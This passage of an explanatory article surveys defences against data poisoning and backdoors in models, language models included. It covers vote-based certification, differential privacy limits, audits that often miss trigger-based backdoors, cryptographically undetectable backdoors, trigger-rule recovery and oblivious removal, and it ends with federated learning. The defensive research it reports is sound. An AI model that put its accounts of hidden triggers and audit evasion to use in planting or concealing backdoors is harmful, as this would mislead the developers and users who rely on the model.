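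To certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, the developer needs a lead of about 500 votes, which takes at least 500 models even if they all agree. If the vote splits 70% to 30%, the lead is only 40% of the votes, so the developer needs 1,250 models.

The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, even if the attacker knows the formula. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool a model trained on clean data.

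The cost is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured how many insertions or deletions the method could withstand while still guaranteeing correct answers for half of the test images:

| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
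| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small colour photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small colour photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small colour photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since fewer than half the answers are right |

Digits are so easy to classify that 50 images are enough to train a useful model, and the vote corrects most of its mistakes. With photographs, which are harder, using more than 50 models lowers accuracy so much that the guarantee gets weaker, even though more models could in principle give a larger lead in the vote.

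The loss is much smaller if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be split among the models. With this method, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy on the photographs, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. But on the web, attackers supply the content itself, so a developer has no large body of trusted material for the models to share.

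Splitting the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's first training stage among 500 language models would give each model 11.8 billion tokens. At the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for about 590 million parameters, roughly the smallest size that Souly and colleagues tested. Running all 500 would take about as much computation as running one model with 295 billion parameters, but each would have learned from only a five-hundredth of the text. The models would rarely write the same paragraph, so they would have to vote on one word at a time, and each word would need its own lead of 500 votes.

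Voting works worst for rare facts, because a fact that appears on 100 pages reaches at most 100 of the models and the rest have to guess. The vote may still be right if the guesses are scattered, but the right answer can't lead by 500 votes unless many of the other models can infer the fact from something else.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence can do much better. If the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an answer right, the conjecture is that a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. A learner that has to read ten million pages to find an obscure fact could tolerate around 100 poisoned pages in a corpus of a billion. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Constant factors still matter in practice, and *Improved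 Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by training several models on each example, in a carefully chosen pattern.

A developer could also use fewer models and accept weaker protection. If a secret formula divided 250 poisoned documents among three models, each would get about 83, and Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100. To get 250 documents into each of two models, and so win the vote, an attacker would have to plant about 750. Planting that many would still take little effort, and each model would have only a third of the data.

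The cyber agencies also recommend combining models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests comparing the models' outputs and investigating any model whose outputs differ from the rest, though it acknowledges that this may take too many resources for lower-risk uses. The models have to learn from different data, because models trained on the same poisoned corpus may all learn the same backdoor and produce matching outputs.

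### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy uses caps and random noise to limit how much any one example can change the outcome of training. The NSA and its partners recommend it only for privacy, but the same limit applies to poisoned examples.

Let $M(D)$ be the model that a randomised training method produces from data $D$, and let $S$ be any set of bad outcomes, such as all models with a certain backdoor. Under pure differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$, adding one example multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Adding $m$ examples applies that factor $m$ times, so if $D'$ is the poisoned data,

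$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{m\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in S]$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and clean training would produce the backdoor by accident once in a million runs. With one poisoned example, the probability of a backdoor is at most 2.7 in a million. With ten, it is at most 2.2%. With 14, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. With 250, the limit is about $10^{108}$ times the clean-training probability.

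To limit the combined effect of 250 poisoned examples to a factor of 2.7, the developer would need to set $\varepsilon$ to 0.004. In the simplest methods, noise grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so this would take 250 times as much noise as $\varepsilon = 1$. Even ordinary amounts of noise can hurt a model's performance on rare groups, as Tory and colleagues found with rare network attacks. Many practical systems use a looser definition that allows a small extra probability of failure, which also grows with the number of poisoned examples.

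The formula gives an upper bound on an attack's success, so an attack may fail even where the bound allows it to succeed. Capping and noise could stop an attack that uses 250 documents in practice, but the developer would have to show this in experiments with attackers who adapt to the defense.

Both this limit and the voting guarantee improve if the developer counts sources instead of documents. If the formula assigns pages to groups by site, 250 poisoned pages on one site can change only one vote. If the privacy limit covers everything from one site, $m$ is 1 instead of 250. The developer needs reliable records of where each document came from, and poisoned comments spread over 250 sites would still count as 250 sources.

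### Questioning the finished model

An auditor looks for bad behaviour in the finished model instead of in its data. Draganov and colleagues also audited models that had learned the faint bias their data filters failed to remove. They used three methods:

- **Automated interrogation.** With Petri, a framework released in 2025, one language model questions the suspect model and another judges the conversation.
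- **Direct questions.** The auditor asks things like "What's your favourite thing?"
- **Prefilled answers.** The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model finish it.

For the last two, GPT-5 judged whether anything seemed suspicious. Direct questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of the models biased towards Ronald Reagan, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Prefilled answers gave mixed results. Petri's scores hardly differed between clean and poisoned models.

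A 30% false positive rate would be unworkable for web pages, but it is less of a problem for finished models, because a developer has only a few and can investigate each alarm at length.

Audits were much less successful against backdoors. In a second set of models, the bias towards Catholicism appeared mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and an auditor who doesn't know this trigger may never mention him. Direct questions and prefilled answers did substantially worse on these models, and Petri again failed to distinguish them from clean ones.

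Mentioning the United States also made the backdoored models name Catholicism more often, though not as often as mentioning Reagan did. Asking questions on a wide range of subjects might therefore expose a backdoor that responds to a topic, but it would be less useful against one that responds to an exact string, such as Souly and colleagues' German backdoor.

These audits covered one family of attacks, so they don't show how often audits succeed in general. Draganov and colleagues suggest giving auditors access to a model's internals and comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

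### How well can a backdoor hide?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company can build in a backdoor based on a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the key can then get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

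Without the key, an auditor who can only query the model would have to break the signature scheme to find even one input on which the model differs from the original. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that these backdoors can persist even if the bank continues to train the model.

A stronger result has been proved for some simple kinds of model. The company trains on the right data with the right program and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. Even an auditor who has the model's parameters and the training data can't tell the tampered model from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

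These results are about a dishonest trainer, who controls far more than someone who posts comments on web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense, because methods such as spectral signatures can find some of them.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit on attackers who use only poisoned data. Kaneko considered the hidden rule that decides which inputs set off the backdoor. If the rule is based on one word, a defender can block that word, but a richer rule lets an attacker keep producing new triggers, so the defender has to recover the rule itself.

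The proof uses the attacker's own method. The attacker teaches the model the rule with a set $S$ of inputs, each labelled according to whether it should set off the backdoor. A defender with a similar set can run the same training. If $B$ is a test of whether the backdoor fires, the function

$$h(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

tells the defender whether a new input $x$ is a trigger, about as accurately as the attacker's own backdoor responds to it. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is therefore also too hard for the attacker to teach that way.

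Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker and the defender improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule depended on a random key that made it as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The defender needs about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and these must include real triggers and resemble the attacker's examples. Someone investigating an incident may have them, but an auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate does not. Triggers reconstructed by an existing search method also worked for moderately complex rules, though the defender then needed more examples. The theorem covers recovering the rule and does not establish whether a defender can detect or remove a backdoor.

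### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without first detecting it to handwashing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

One defense starts from an old way of correcting a faulty program. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking for $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has the program add the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, since $0.85^3 \approx 0.61$. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certain to be right.

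A similar method works for a model of a simple relationship. Suppose the correct answer to $x$ is $2x + 1$, and a backdoored model gives it everywhere except at $x = 3$, where it returns 100. The defender queries the model at 5 and 7, gets 11 and 15, and extends the line back to find 7 at $x = 3$. When the model has many input variables, the defender draws lines through the input in question, extrapolates from a random pair of points on each line, and takes the median of the answers. Each point on its own could be anywhere in the range of possible inputs, so the attacker can't corrupt the points the defender is likely to query without making the model visibly inaccurate.

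Randomised smoothing, a more common defence, makes several copies of an input with small random changes and combines the model's answers to them. An attacker can defeat this by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input.

For nearly linear relationships, the 2024 method needs no new training data, and the number of model queries doesn't grow with the number of input values. Its guarantee resembles that of differential privacy, because the user gets essentially the same answers whether or not someone planted a backdoor. The method assumes only that the model has good average accuracy, which the defender can test on random examples.

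This approach reduces precision. For a model with $n$ input values, the basic method guarantees an error of at most $\delta$ only if the original model is usually accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, that bound is about 61,000 times smaller than $\delta$. The loss is smaller if the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

The defender also has to know what kind of relationship between inputs and outputs the model should have learned. Goldwasser and colleagues have methods for nearly linear functions, for polynomials, and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of a similarly simple description of what a language model should say. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

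### Which defences carry over to federated learning?

In principle, voting extends easily to federated learning. The server permanently assigns each client to one group and trains a separate model with each group, so one malicious client can change only one vote. The server can still use secure aggregation, because it needs only the sum of each group's updates.

Suppose 100 phones in a million are malicious, the upper limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. Certifying an answer would require a lead of about 200 votes. With 300 groups, each model would still have about 3,300 phones to learn from, which may be enough for a simple task. But each phone would have to run 300 models, or send what its user types to a server that does. The server would also have to stop a phone from joining several groups, which is difficult if the system keeps no client identifiers.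 With ten hospitals in ten groups, each model would learn from only one hospital, which defeats the purpose of training together.

In federated learning, differential privacy can cover everything a client sends, so $m$ is the number of malicious clients. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one malicious hospital can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most 2.7. But with only ten hospitals, enough noise to hide one hospital's influence would also hide much of what the model could learn from the others. Noise does less harm with a million phones, but 100 malicious phones would raise the limit to $e^{100}$, which is too high to offer any protection.

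| Defence | Web corpus | Federated learning | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | The developer can delete a bad source and retrain | Contracts and device checks show who took part | Trusted sources that turn malicious |
| Voting | Groups of documents or sites | Groups of clients | Knowledge that few sources hold |
| Differential privacy | Limits each document or site | Limits each client | Attackers with many documents, sites or clients |
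| Audits | The developer can search the training text for the cause of a strange answer | The server can question the model but has no training data to search | Backdoors with unknown triggers |
| Removal without detection | Works for simple relationships | Works for simple relationships | Language models and most other large networks |

Kaneko's theorem covers backdoors that enter through labelled examples, so it applies to a client that trains honestly on mislabelled data but not to model poisoning. A client has much less control over the model than the dishonest trainer in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper, because other clients also change it. Whether a client could plant a backdoor as well hidden as that trainer's remains an open question.

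Federated systems are also harder to repair. With secure aggregation, an operator who identifies a malicious client can't subtract that client's past updates, because the server received only totals. The operator can instead restore a copy of the model saved before the client first took part, if they know when that was, and repeat the later rounds with the remaining clients.
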